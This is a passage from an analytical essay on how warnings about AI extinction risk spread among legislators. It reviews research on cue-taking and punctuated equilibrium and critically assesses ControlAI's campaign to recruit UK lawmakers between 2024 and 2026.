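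Each of these explanations became attractive only after people knew Coxon's post had succeeded. With one success and seven other warnings, it is easy to find a trait that only the success has. Suppose researchers list 100 traits that have no effect on whether a warning spreads, such as the day of the week, and each warning has a one in eight chance of having each trait. On average, about five of the traits will be true of Coxon's warning and none of the others, and any of those five could be mistaken for the reason it spread.

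The list of eight contains only warnings that journalists and campaigners still remember. Noahpinion names two more former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Steven Adler, and there must be many warnings that almost nobody noticed. Some of those probably also had blunt wording, a personal sacrifice or support from colleagues, so the list cannot show how often warnings with these features fail.

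A better test is whether anyone can predict success in advance. In *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems* (2016), Travis Martin and colleagues tried to predict how far Twitter posts would spread. Even with detailed information about each post, its author and the author's past success, their best models explained less than half the variation. Those models predicted ordinary differences between posts, and success as rare as Coxon's is presumably harder to predict.

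People close to the events were no better at predicting the response. Coxon said it surprised him. The writer Claire Berlinski disagreed with Josh of Arc's essay on the week's events. She saw only "a minor social media brouhaha" and predicted that it would have no effect in Congress, although dozens of members were already calling for action.

A warning is more likely to spread when the public is already uneasy about AI, a recent incident makes the danger easier to picture, the claim is short enough to repeat, and insiders confirm it while people are paying attention. "Pacing the Frontier" met several of these conditions and still didn't spread widely, so they probably improve a warning's chances without guaranteeing success. This gives campaigners a reason to make many attempts rather than perfect one statement. If each warning had an independent 5 percent chance of spreading widely, there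 would be a 64 percent chance that at least one of 20 did, though audiences might tire of hearing them.

Later warnings test these explanations more fairly, because people proposed the explanations before those warnings appeared. In November 2026, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that humanity could lose control of superintelligence and that the next year would matter greatly. He was more senior than Coxon or Hubinger and still in his job, and the public was at least as familiar with the danger as it had been when they spoke. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* included responses from only two members of Congress, Sanders, who had proposed banning superintelligence before Coxon resigned, and Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona. A single early news story could easily have missed others. A full count of the lawmakers who responded to Wang, including how many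 had never spoken about AI risk before, would show whether a senior insider and a worried public are enough for a warning to spread.

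## How attention passes from one lawmaker to another

After a warning about AI reaches a legislature, a member has to raise it. Supporters must then persuade colleagues who know little about the issue, a committee chair who decides which subjects get a hearing, and leaders who decide which bills get a vote. Ordinary members can copy one another at the early stages but have much less influence over the later ones, so an issue can spread to half the members without coming up for a vote.

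### Who speaks first

A lawmaker who raises a new subject is often following the lead of people outside the chamber. In *Who Leads?*, Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019) compared what members of Congress and the public wrote on Twitter each day in 2013 and 2014 to find out who those people are. They collected 651,116 tweets by members of Congress, and millions more from about 25,000 randomly chosen American users, 10,000 followers of large news outlets and 10,000 supporters of each party. A user counted as a party's supporter if they followed at least three of its members of Congress and none of the other party's.

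Software sorted the tweets into topics, 46 of which were political issues, such as the minimum wage and Ebola. The researchers then tested how well each group's attention to an issue over the previous seven days predicted the other groups' attention to it.

If Republican supporters give an issue 10 percentage points more of their attention for one day, the model predicts a cumulative increase of about 3 points in the attention of each party's members of Congress over the next 15 days. A 10-point rise among Republicans in Congress predicts only about 1.25 points among Republican supporters, and the same rise among Democrats in Congress predicts 0.75. Democratic members likewise followed Democratic supporters most closely. The random sample of users had the least influence on members of Congress, at about 2 points for Democrats and 1.5 for Republicans, though both parties followed it slightly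 more in 2014, an election year.

Members of Congress therefore seem to follow their supporters more than they lead them. But Barberá and colleagues stress that their evidence is not causal. A court ruling, for instance, might catch the attention of keen supporters one day and lawmakers the next without either group influencing the other. To account for news coverage, the researchers included tweets from 36 large outlets, which predicted everyone else's attention better than the reverse. Members of Congress write about politics far more than other users, so large shifts in attention are more likely to start with them, though a shift of the same size has more effect when it starts with their supporters. The data also predate 2016, when Twitter began ranking posts by predicted interest.

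Tweets are also very different from formal legislative business. Bernardi, Bischof and Wouters (2020) found that legislative agendas in four Western democracies over almost 40 years responded to the public's priorities, as measured in surveys, but rarely to protest. Walgrave and colleagues found no such independent link with congressional hearings from month to month.

If the pattern Barberá and colleagues found still holds, a lawmaker doesn't need to wait for most voters to care about AI risk before raising it. A few thousand engaged supporters may be enough. Fear of ridicule, or having supporters who are interested in something else, is more likely to stop a lawmaker from speaking first.

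### Why colleagues follow

*Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) describes what can happen when nobody checks a proposal. In 1971, Tom Moore, a member of the Texas House of Representatives, introduced a resolution to honour Albert DeSalvo, better known as the Boston Strangler, for his "unconventional techniques involving population control". The House passed the resolution unanimously and without debate. Moore, who had meant it as a prank, then set it aside.

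Lawmakers face thousands of proposals in a session and can't study most of them, so they often adopt the position of a colleague they trust, a practice called cue-taking. If the colleague knows the subject and wants the same things as the lawmaker, the lawmaker ends up with roughly the position that careful study would have produced. Cue-takers choose whom to follow, whereas people in the information cascade model treat everyone ahead of them as equally well informed. Choosing should make mistakes less common, but one expert's mistake can still spread to everyone who trusts that expert.

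In two classic studies, John Kingdon (1973) and Donald Matthews and James Stimson (1975) asked members of the US House of Representatives how they decided to vote. Kingdon described members who waited until the last minute, often after the vote had started, to ask a colleague what to do. According to Zelizer, members' answers imply that cues from colleagues mattered in 40 percent of votes in Kingdon's study and 75 percent in Matthews and Stimson's. Later work that inferred influence from voting records instead of interviews put the figure at about 10 percent.

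Lawmakers also seem to change whom they follow when a colleague becomes better informed. *Expertise, Networks, and Influence in Congress* (Fong 2020) looks at members who joined a new committee in the middle of a term. According to the Niskanen Center, colleagues who usually cosponsored bills with such a member began to vote with them more often on that committee's subjects. Friendship alone can't easily explain this, because the colleagues were friendly with the member before the appointment.

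Many lawmakers have no trusted colleague who is well informed about AI risk. The ranking member who thought it wasteful to have aides study AI in depth told Solender that a select committee, a panel set up for one subject, could "do that work for me". The member was asking for someone to take cues from. That is an efficient way to divide the work, but it would make the choice of panel members very important. If most of Congress relied on the same dozen people, it would adopt any blind spots they shared.

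### An experiment with officemates

Colleagues who take cues from each other usually have similar views and similar voters, so they would often agree without any influence. Zelizer dealt with this by giving information to legislators at random and then watching the people who shared their offices. He ran two experiments in a US state legislature that he doesn't name, and later published them as *Is Position-Taking Contagious?*

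A staff member of the legislature's bipartisan Veterans Caucus briefed legislators on veterans' bills in one-on-one meetings, explaining the problem each bill addressed, its cost and the laws it would change. The first experiment involved 76 legislators and the second 81, with 16 bills in each. Each briefed legislator heard about four of the 16, chosen at random. Most legislators shared a suite with one or two colleagues, who always belonged to the same party and tended to be friends from similar districts. Zelizer could therefore compare bills on which an officemate had been briefed with bills on which nobody in the suite had.

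The study measured cosponsorship, in which a legislator publicly adds their name to a colleague's bill. When no one in their office suite had been briefed, legislators cosponsored about 10 percent of the bills. Briefing only the legislator raised this by 4.5 percentage points, and briefing only the officemate raised it by 3.5 points, nearly 80 percent as much. Briefing both raised it by 11.8 points, well above the 8-point sum of the separate effects, so cues from an officemate seem to reinforce other information instead of replacing it.

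The 80 percent figure is much less certain than it sounds. Given the standard errors, the effect through an officemate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 6.6 points, and the direct effect from 0.8 to 8.2. The effect Zelizer measured would turn ten new cosponsors into about 18. If the additional eight then brought in 6.4 more, and so on, the total would eventually reach 50. But a suite holds only two or three people, so the chain would soon have to spread to other suites, and Zelizer didn't measure whether it did.

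The timing suggests that officemates waited to see what their colleague would do. In *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow*, Zelizer (2019) explains that the session lasted about 14 weeks, with briefings between weeks 5 and 8. Briefed legislators began to sign on around week 8 or 9, but the effect on their officemates appeared only around week 10, or even 12.

The effect of briefing a lawmaker's officemate also depended on whether a vote was coming. For the 15 bills that reached the floor, such a briefing raised cosponsorship by 8.6 points. For the 17 that failed in committee, it made almost no difference (0.3 points), although briefing the lawmaker directly did have an effect. This is consistent with Kingdon's claim that lawmakers ask for advice only when they have to decide.

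That finding limits how much this kind of cue-taking can explain sudden political attention to AI. When dozens of members of Congress made statements in September 2026, leaders had not scheduled a vote on any broad AI safety bill, so members had no immediate decision to ask a colleague about. They may still have copied one another, but probably for other reasons, such as publicity or fear of looking complacent.

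Veterans' bills are also an easy case, because both parties liked them and the information came from a trusted source inside the legislature. In the second experiment, an advocate from a veterans' interest group briefed some of the legislators instead of a staff member. The *Supplementary Materials for "Is Position-Taking Contagious?"* (2018) report that the advocate's briefings raised cosponsorship by only 0.7 points, compared with 4.4 for the staff member's. Both estimates have large margins of error, so the gap could be due to chance. Still, people who lobby lawmakers about AI are in the advocate's position, so expecting the staff member's results would be risky.

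### Neighbours by alphabet and by lottery

The legislators Zelizer studied had mostly chosen their officemates. Other researchers have looked for settings where lawmakers are placed next to each other at random, or nearly at random.

In the European Parliament, members sit with their political group, an alliance of similar parties from different countries. Most groups seat everyone except their leaders roughly alphabetically. Harmon, Fisman and Kamenica (2018), in *Peer Effects in Legislative Voting*, used this rule to compare neighbours with other pairs from the same group, allowing for the possibility that people with similar surnames have similar backgrounds. Their data covered 3.1 million votes that 1,261 members cast on 5,297 proposals between 2006 and 2010.

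Two members of the same group voted differently 8.55 percent of the time. Sitting side by side lowered this by 0.6 percentage points, or about 7 percent. The effect was about a tenth as large as that of coming from the same country, and it disappeared when members sat two seats apart. It was larger, at 1.2 to 1.4 points, when both neighbours were women or both came from the same country. In votes decided by a margin of 1 percent or less, it was nearly 2 points.

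Neighbours' influence on each other went beyond copying the vote they saw in the next seat. The Parliament meets in both Brussels and Strasbourg, and the rows end in different places in the two chambers. In the autumn of 2009, for example, Joly and Keller, two members of the Greens' group, sat together in Strasbourg but were separated by the end of a row in Brussels. Harmon and colleagues found that pairs who had been neighbours in one city disagreed about half a point less in the other, even after allowing for where they were sitting at the time. Whether a pair would sit together in future made no difference, as expected if the seating was the cause.

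The same study shows that ordinary comparisons can mislead. In groups that did not seat members alphabetically, disagreement was about 3 points lower between neighbours than between other pairs, five times the effect found with alphabetical seating. Much of that gap presumably arose because people sat with colleagues who already agreed with them.

Newly elected members of the US House choose their offices in an order set by lottery, so which colleagues they end up near depends partly on chance. Rogowski and Sinclair (2012), in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Social Interaction with Endogenous Networks*, used the lottery to study the eight Congresses that began between 1997 and 2011. They found no evidence that having offices close together affected how members voted or which bills they cosponsored.

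The study behind that result, which is often contrasted with the other two, could not have detected an effect as small as the one in the European Parliament. In a supplementary analysis of the first 150 votes of each term, Rogowski and Sinclair estimated that sharing a building raised the rate at which two members agreed by about 4 percent, with a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points either way. Alphabetical neighbours in the European Parliament agreed about 92.05 percent of the time instead of 91.45, a rise of less than 1 percent. Harmon and colleagues also point out that the House data don't rule out nearby offices affecting cosponsorship more than a shared party does.

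### How the results fit together

| Study | Possible influence | Source of random variation | Act | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zelizer | Officemates, mostly by choice | Briefings given at random | Cosponsorship | Up 3.5 points from about 10 percent |
| Harmon and colleagues | Neighbours in the same political group | Alphabetical seating | Votes | Disagreement down 0.6 points from 8.55 percent |
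| Rogowski and Sinclair | House members with nearby offices | Lottery for choosing offices | Votes and cosponsorship | None found, with wide margins of error |

The lawmakers' relationships probably explain much of the difference. Officemates in the legislature Zelizer studied were often friends, while two members of Congress on the same corridor may never speak. Lowe and Jo (2024) observe that recent evidence of influence between legislators almost always concerns trusted peers in like-minded circles. The larger effects among women and among members from the same country in the European Parliament are consistent with this explanation.

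Cosponsoring a bill also differs from voting on one. It takes only a signature and party leaders rarely apply pressure over it, while a vote has consequences and leaders watch it closely. A neighbour has less chance of changing a lawmaker's vote when the party has already settled it.

Zelizer also gave one officemate new information to pass on. The other two studies only measured whether people placed near each other came to act alike, and most neighbours have nothing to tell each other about most bills. A lawmaker who has just had a detailed briefing on AI may therefore influence friends far more than the seating research suggests, while one with only a vague worry may not influence anyone.

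These studies offer little evidence that attention to AI risk can spread across party lines. No suite in Zelizer's experiments contained members of different parties, and Harmon and colleagues compared only members of the same group. Zelizer warns that if cues travel mainly between allies, better information could make each party more united without bringing the two closer together.

All three studies also measured positions on bills already before a legislature. Nobody has run a similar experiment on whether one lawmaker's speech or post makes a colleague raise a new subject. The effect might be larger, since a post takes less effort than a signature, or smaller, since no pending decision forces the colleague to think about the subject.

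### From signatures to a hearing and a vote

Cosponsors help a bill partly by showing committee chairs and party leaders how widely it appeals. They are a weak signal, because signing on is a small commitment and some cosponsors know only what a friend told them about the bill. Signing a public letter is usually an even smaller commitment, since it doesn't tie signatories to any particular legal text.

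Many lawmakers fail to cosponsor a bill simply because they have never heard of it. Zelizer reports that legislators often cosponsored bills during floor debate because that was when they first learned of them. Most AI bills never reach floor debate, so lawmakers don't get that chance to learn of them.

More proposals stop in committee than at any other stage. Even among the veterans' bills in Zelizer's experiments, which appealed to both parties, 17 of 32 failed there. A chair can stop a bill without arguing against it by leaving it off the calendar. A chair is more likely to hold a hearing if the subject interests them, if their party's leaders don't mind, and if the hearing is likely to bring good publicity, as it is during a media storm. These conditions depend little on how many ordinary members have spoken, although a long list of cosponsors from the chair's own party makes refusing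 more awkward.

Another problem is that AI concerns many committees, including those responsible for commerce, defence, science and the courts, so each can claim the subject or leave it to the others. A select committee would settle who is responsible. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed one in September 2026, and Lieu had privately suggested the same to the Democratic leaders in the House, according to Solender. Some members privately objected that it might intrude on existing committees, but most of Solender's sources thought the idea had wide support and a decent chance.

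The majority party's leaders control the last step in the House, because they normally decide which bills come to the floor. They have little reason to choose a bill that would divide their own members or give the other party a success. A majority of the House, usually 218 members, can bypass them by signing a discharge petition, which forces a vote on a bill that a committee has held for long enough. But majority-party members who sign are openly defying their leaders, even if the petition falls short. Because signatures are public, each member can wait to see whether enough others will take that risk.

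When leaders refuse, interested members often promise to act later. Representative Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, told Solender that AI should be one of his party's top priorities in the next Congress, and many of his colleagues also talked about acting in 2027 if they won a majority. Members may be sincere, but they make these promises before they know what else will need their time that year.

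A campaign may achieve more by winning over one committee chair than by winning over 50 members who don't control the agenda. Those members matter most if the chair takes cues from some of them or if one of them later becomes a chair.

### Long calms and sudden jumps

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that obstacles like these cause policy to change in bursts. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, after a theory in biology that species stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly.

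Lawmakers can deal with only a few subjects at once, so they leave most subjects to specialists who are comfortable with existing policy. Warnings from outside have little effect at first. If outside pressure keeps growing, it eventually passes a threshold, and the subject moves from the specialists to the whole legislature. Many people then discover the problem at about the same time and compete to respond to it. The response may be larger than the latest news would justify, because it makes up for years of neglect and because politicians are reacting to each other.

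One of Baumgartner and Jones's main examples was civilian nuclear power. For decades, Congress left the subject largely to its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which promoted the industry. From the late 1960s, critics took their safety and environmental concerns to other committees, the courts and state governments. The industry's image collapsed, and in 1977 Congress abolished the joint committee. The case illustrates a risk of creating an AI select committee. A single expert panel can give a neglected subject steady attention, but it can also become friendly with the industry and keep critics out.

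Resistance alone can produce jumps. Suppose the evidence about AI justifies raising its share of congressional hearings by half a percentage point every year, but chairs do nothing until the share is three points too low. The share stays flat for five years, then rises three points in the sixth. The sixth year looks like a panic to a newspaper reader, although the evidence has grown at a steady pace throughout.

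To look for this pattern in real institutions, researchers calculate how much each budget category, or each topic's share of hearings or laws, changes from one year to the next, then plot all the changes in one chart. If governments adjusted smoothly to many small, independent pieces of news, the changes would form a bell curve. Budgets instead tend to have more tiny and enormous changes than a bell curve would, and fewer moderate ones.

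The usual measure of this shape is kurtosis. To calculate it, researchers take each change's distance from the average, raise it to the fourth power, average the results and divide by the square of the variance. Very large changes therefore count heavily. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and the six years in the example have a kurtosis of 4.2. Since one extreme year can dominate kurtosis, many researchers prefer a related measure, L-kurtosis, which gives extreme values less weight.

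In 2003, Jones, Tracy Sulkin and Heather Larsen compared several American institutions and found that change was more abrupt where acting was harder. Federal budgets changed more abruptly than congressional hearings did. This supports the idea that resistance makes change more abrupt, because a budget needs agreement from many people, while a hearing needs little more than a willing committee chair. By this reasoning, speeches and posts about AI should increase more smoothly than hearings, and hearings more smoothly than laws.

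High kurtosis doesn't show that lawmakers copied each other, since the chairs in the example jumped without paying attention to each other. Combining calm topics with turbulent ones can also produce high kurtosis. Suppose that nine topics in ten typically change by one point a year and the tenth by five, and that each follows its own perfect bell curve. Together they have a kurtosis of about 16, even though no single topic has unusual jumps. Sudden outside events can also make attention jump. For example, the jump in witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2023 came just after the release of ChatGPT, which hundreds of lawmakers could have noticed independently.

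It is also hard to show that a jump in attention was an overreaction, because that requires knowing what the right response would have been, and nobody knows that for AI risk. A legislature that goes from two hearings a year to 20 may have panicked or may have finally given the subject the time it deserved.

Records from the years before a jump in attention can help tell stored-up pressure from lawmakers copying one another. If resistance was the main cause, proposals and requests for hearings should have been piling up in those years while the same few chairs and leaders turned them away. Congress had passed very few of the many AI bills its members introduced, so proposals on AI in general had clearly been piling up. Few of those bills concerned human extinction, so the backlog explains a jump in attention to AI better than a jump in attention to extinction risk.

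## A campaign to recruit UK lawmakers, 2024 to 2026

ControlAI is a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. In late 2024, its staff began contacting UK lawmakers they had never met and offering each a briefing on the risk of human extinction from AI. In every briefing, they asked the lawmaker to back a public statement. By May 2026, 125 had done so, including members of both Houses of Parliament and of the legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

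The campaign's staff began by winning over lawmakers one at a time. ControlAI believes support then spread more like a cascade, because supporters started to bring in their colleagues.

### Inside the briefings

ControlAI's four-sentence *Campaign Statement* reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and asks the UK to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation" of the most powerful AI.

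In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) describes about the first six months of meetings, most of which she led with a colleague. She thought lawmakers would have little reason to believe a campaigner who just told them that AI could kill everyone, so she started with the extinction statement of May 2023 and let them read the list of signatories. She then explained how developers train AI systems and why they don't fully understand the results.

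García Martínez estimated that 80 to 85 percent of the lawmakers she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using chatbots for tasks such as drafting a speech. One aide told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". MPs typically had three to five staff, many of whom spent most of their time on constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords had no staff. These are one campaigner's impressions of people who agreed to a meeting, so they may not describe Parliament as a whole.

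Some lawmakers suspected that technology executives were exaggerating the danger to attract investment. One assumed that a company's board would stop any project that posed an unacceptable risk. Others argued that a society that couldn't remove suicide videos from the internet had no chance of managing something as powerful as advanced AI. Some people thought that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil before it could scheme against its developers.

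In a later account, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recalls a lawmaker who interrupted her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She has since tried to mention possible next steps earlier in the conversation. She also found that a lawmaker's background mattered more than their party, though she had expected Labour and Conservative meetings to feel quite different. For example, experience of computer science made a difference, as did an interest in environmental problems that countries can solve only together.

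The first MPs and aides who saw the statement told her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 people signed it. People who work in Parliament may therefore overestimate how reluctant their colleagues are to discuss the subject, which would keep some worried lawmakers silent. However, those who signed had usually just heard a long argument for signing, so their signatures don't show that they were worried beforehand.

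### The theory that support compounds

García Martínez divides the campaign's growth into three stages. The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win, because signing seemed riskier when hardly anyone else had. The total then rose steadily to between 40 and 50 as staff gave more briefings. After that, she writes, each new supporter took less effort, because existing supporters introduced staff to colleagues, constituents sent more emails, and lawmakers felt safer once they saw people they trusted on the list. By February 2026, she thought the message was "spreading faster and faster".

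This resembles Granovetter's threshold model. ControlAI expects the same effect, but weaker, between countries. Its staff in Canada, Germany and the United States could tell lawmakers from the start that dozens of British lawmakers had already signed, an example the first British supporters didn't have.

If the theory is right, the number of supporters per briefing should have risen over time, and support should have kept growing even when staff gave fewer briefings. Under steady recruitment, the number of supporters per briefing would have stayed about the same.

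### Whether support accelerated

Most of the dated figures come from ControlAI's own posts and reports. García Martínez had briefed over 70 lawmakers by mid-May 2025, and one in three had signed, which implies about 24 supporters. On November 11, ControlAI (2025) announced its 90th supporter, Lord Goldsmith, less than a week after announcing that it had 85. On December 9, Hersey (2025) reported in *More than 100 UK lawmakers call for AI regulation* that the total had passed 100. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Miotti, 2026) gives a total of more than 110 by the end of January 2026.

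The count of 125 on May 5 comes from an assessment of the campaign on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people interested in doing good as efficiently as possible. The assessment is by lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, and a co-author. On July 30, the number was still only "more than 125", according to Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*

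| Period | Supporters at the end | New supporters per month |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 to mid-May 2025 | About 24 | 4 |
| Mid-May to about November 6, 2025 | 85 | 11 |
| November 6 to December 9, 2025 | Just over 100 | 14 |
| December 9, 2025 to May 5, 2026 | 125 | 5 |
| May 5 to July 30, 2026 | More than 125 | Probably very few |

Support grew faster during 2025, but its growth had already slowed by the time García Martínez wrote that it was spreading faster and faster, and may almost have stopped by the summer. Fewer than one in ten UK lawmakers had signed, so ControlAI still had people to ask, though it may have run out of those who were easy to persuade. Its priorities had also changed, as its founder, Miotti, wanted it to turn support into policy in 2026. If signatures slowed because staff were busy with legislation, the campaign still depended on staff recruiting lawmakers.

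The campaign looks more successful when measured by supporters per briefing. By mid-May 2025, García Martínez had held about 78 introductory meetings, including eight with aides only, and ControlAI had roughly 0.3 supporters per meeting. By February 2026, she had held 140 meetings and ControlAI had at least 110 supporters, or about 0.8 per meeting. Between those dates, she held 62 meetings and ControlAI gained about 86 supporters. At the original rate, it would have gained about 20.

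The increase in new supporters per meeting is probably real, although García Martínez counted only her own meetings and colleagues may have held others. Even if colleagues had held 30 more meetings in the second period, there would have been more than 0.9 new supporters per meeting, three times the original rate.

A cascade is only one possible explanation. Some lawmakers may have signed months after their briefing, and the pitch presumably improved with practice. García Martínez also mentions outside events, such as the spread of tools for making fake sexual images of real people, which led some lawmakers to take more interest in AI.

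The assessment's figures help separate these explanations. lgonza reports that 48.5 percent of lawmakers who had not signed before their briefing later signed. If ControlAI had briefed about 150 such lawmakers by May 2026, around 73 signed after a briefing, and the other 52 or so signed before one or without one.

The share of briefed lawmakers who signed rose from about a third of the first 70 to an apparent 61 percent of the next 80. But late signatures from the first group could account for the entire rise. If ten of the first 70 signed after mid-May 2025 and were counted with the next 80, the rate would be 49 percent in both groups.

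The 52 who signed without a briefing are better evidence that support was spreading by itself. ControlAI's UK subscribers sent lawmakers more than 10,000 emails, but lgonza estimates that these won only five to ten of the signatures. Some of the remaining 40 or so lawmakers probably followed a colleague, and García Martínez says that lawmakers' public statements drew in people whom ControlAI had never contacted. Others may have replied to an email from ControlAI's staff, in which case ControlAI still recruited them directly.

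A rough calculation gives an upper limit on how much lawmakers influenced each other. At the original rate, 140 briefings would have produced about 47 supporters. If colleagues recruited the rest of the 110, each supporter brought in 0.57 more on average, since 47 ÷ (1 − 0.57) is about 110. When each supporter brings in fewer than one more, growth fades unless somebody keeps recruiting, as also seems to have happened in 2026. The campaign therefore looks like recruitment with some help from imitation, and it did not set off a cascade that could continue without the campaigners.

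ControlAI could test this much better with its own dated records of briefings, introductions, refusals and signatures. Outsiders can check supporters' names and faces on the group's website, but not the number of briefings or the success rate.

### What a signature costs

lgonza rates the commitment that ControlAI asks for as high, because lawmakers must publicly support controversial regulation on a technical subject. The word "extinction" does carry some risk of ridicule. But the statement attributes the warning about extinction to other people, and asks the government only to keep an existing promise. A Labour MP can sign it without opposing party policy, and a Conservative can sign it as a criticism of a Labour government. It doesn't mention a ban on superintelligence, which is what ControlAI actually wants.

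Most signatories also risked less by signing than an MP would. Of the 125, 32 belonged to the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures and had no vote at Westminster. The other 93 were split almost evenly between the Lords, who are not elected, and the Commons. About 46 were therefore MPs, or 7 percent of the House of Commons.

Some signatories might have spoken out without ControlAI, such as Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, who had presumably heard the argument long before ControlAI was active in Parliament. lgonza accepts that nobody knows how many such people there are, but thinks ControlAI must have been the main cause because lawmakers in no other country had acknowledged the risk so strongly. That reasoning is weak because British lawmakers may have been unusually receptive from the start. The UK had hosted the first international summit on AI safety in 2023, and its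 government had promised legislation.

An experiment could settle the question cheaply. ControlAI could list the lawmakers it hasn't yet approached, invite a random half of them now and the rest in six months, then compare how many in each half spoke publicly about AI risk before the second round of invitations. Zelizer's study of veterans' bills used a similar design.

### Comparison with other campaigns

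The assessment mainly compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, on subjects from climate change to Palestinian rights. lgonza and the co-author chose the eight for variety and estimated how fast each campaign had recruited politicians, how many staff it had used and what advantages it had started with. They concluded that ControlAI was among the fastest and most efficient. About three of its staff worked on the UK Parliament and the devolved legislatures, and they won roughly 94 supporters a year, or 31 per staff member.

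The assessment isn't fully independent. Both its writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. They let ControlAI comment on a draft and got some of their data from its staff. They disclosed all this and invited criticism.

Their comparison also mixes different kinds of politicians. ControlAI's total includes members of the Lords and the devolved legislatures, while some of the other totals include only MPs. The last column of the table uses their figures to compare MPs alone.

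| Campaign | Aim | Politicians who signed | Time | All politicians per year | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Regulation of the most powerful AI | 125 | 16 months | 94 | About 35 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | 35 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 87 |
| The Big Ask | A binding climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 118 |

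Among MPs, ControlAI gained supporters no faster than Zero Hour and much more slowly than the other two. Its advantage in efficiency is also uncertain. lgonza estimates that Zero Hour had one or two people working on Parliament. Each would have gained between 22 and 45 supporters a year, a range that includes ControlAI's 31. The assessment counts from December 2024, but García Martínez says she began asking lawmakers to support the statement in September 2024. Counting from then would reduce the overall rate from 94 supporters a year to 75.

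Even so, the results are impressive for such a small team. Experienced Labour figures ran the People's Pledge, and 61 percent of the public already supported its aim. The Big Ask had a coalition of more than 100 organisations and about 200,000 letter-writers, and it asked MPs only to sign a motion. ControlAI started with no contacts in Parliament and a subject that most lawmakers had hardly thought about. lgonza found only one sitting legislator in any country, the California congressman Ted Lieu, who had signed a statement on extinction from AI before ControlAI's campaign.

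Support of this kind can also disappear quickly. The Conservative Environment Network, another of the eight campaigns, fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 at the 2024 general election, when the Conservatives lost heavily. ControlAI's supporters come from several parties, which should protect it from one party's defeat, but its MPs have not faced an election since signing.

### From signatures to parliamentary business

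In December 2025, some MPs used debates and newspaper articles to call for a prohibition on superintelligence, according to García Martínez. Members of the House of Lords raised the threat of superintelligence in two debates in January 2026, one of which was specifically about an international moratorium. Peers repeatedly asked ministers whether the government would consider a ban.

The official research available to members made more cautious claims than the campaign did. A House of Lords Library briefing on loss of control, written around that time, said experts agreed that current AI systems couldn't undermine human control, but that some systems had begun to show rudimentary versions of the abilities they would need to do so.

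On March 18, 2026, a group of MPs proposed an amendment to a government cyber security bill. The Labour MP Alex Sobel drafted it with advice from ControlAI, and 11 Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs backed it. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency, such as one likely to disrupt critical infrastructure on a large scale or cause widespread loss of life. The minister would also have to report on what might cause such an emergency, including the development of superintelligence. lgonza calls it the first proposed UK legislation to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national security.

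The Commons had not considered the amendment by early May. In June, ControlAI mentioned only the amendment's backers and coverage in The Telegraph, not a vote. Opposition and backbench amendments seldom pass without the government's agreement, so the amendment's main effect may have been to make ministers state a position.

Sobel also introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted to prevent the development of superintelligence in the UK and beyond. ControlAI was still inviting lawmakers to present the bill in June, so Sobel probably introduced it later in the year. It is a private member's bill, which comes from an individual lawmaker instead of the government. Such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

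Some supporters have gone well beyond the statement they signed. Des Browne, a former defence secretary who sits in the Lords, called for an international prohibition in a commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank. Browne (2026) argues that every government should be able to agree on a prohibition, because no state gains from a technology that nobody can control. Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP now in the Lords, was leading the campaign in Parliament by July, according to Ahmed.

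But active supporters seem to be a minority of signatories. lgonza counts 20 public statements about extinction risk that came from the briefings. Even if a different signatory made each one, only 16 percent of signatories had made such a statement. Even if all 11 MPs behind the amendment had signed ControlAI's statement, they would make up about a quarter of the MPs who signed it.

ControlAI has also recruited mainly lawmakers who don't control the agenda. The government decides how the Commons spends most of its time, and ministers hear far more from the AI industry than from its critics. lgonza found records of at least 530 ministerial meetings related to AI from October 2024 to December 2025, of which ControlAI attended about one. In meetings held by the department responsible for AI policy, industry representatives outnumbered everyone else 8.7 to one. Many of those meetings may have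 been about investment or public services rather than safety. Still, a minister who had never heard from ControlAI could easily regard 125 signatures as a minor concern.

### The same method in other countries

ControlAI has used the same approach in Canada, Germany and the United States, but no comparable counts of supporters exist for those countries. The number of meetings is a weaker measure of support, because agreeing to a briefing doesn't commit a lawmaker to anything.

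In Canada, one staff member briefed 89 lawmakers in about six months, according to lgonza. In the UK, García Martínez briefed about 70 in roughly the same time, usually with a colleague. The difference is consistent with British support having made Canadian lawmakers easier to reach, but the Canadian campaign also started with a tested pitch. Miotti says the campaign led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence, where he and several other critics of superintelligence testified. Canada may therefore have moved from private briefings to formal parliamentary business faster than the UK did, and with a much smaller campaign.

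ControlAI's record is shortest in Germany, where it had one member of staff in early 2026. Miotti reported at that time that the number of lawmakers briefed in Germany and Canada combined had risen from about 50 to more than 100 in two months.

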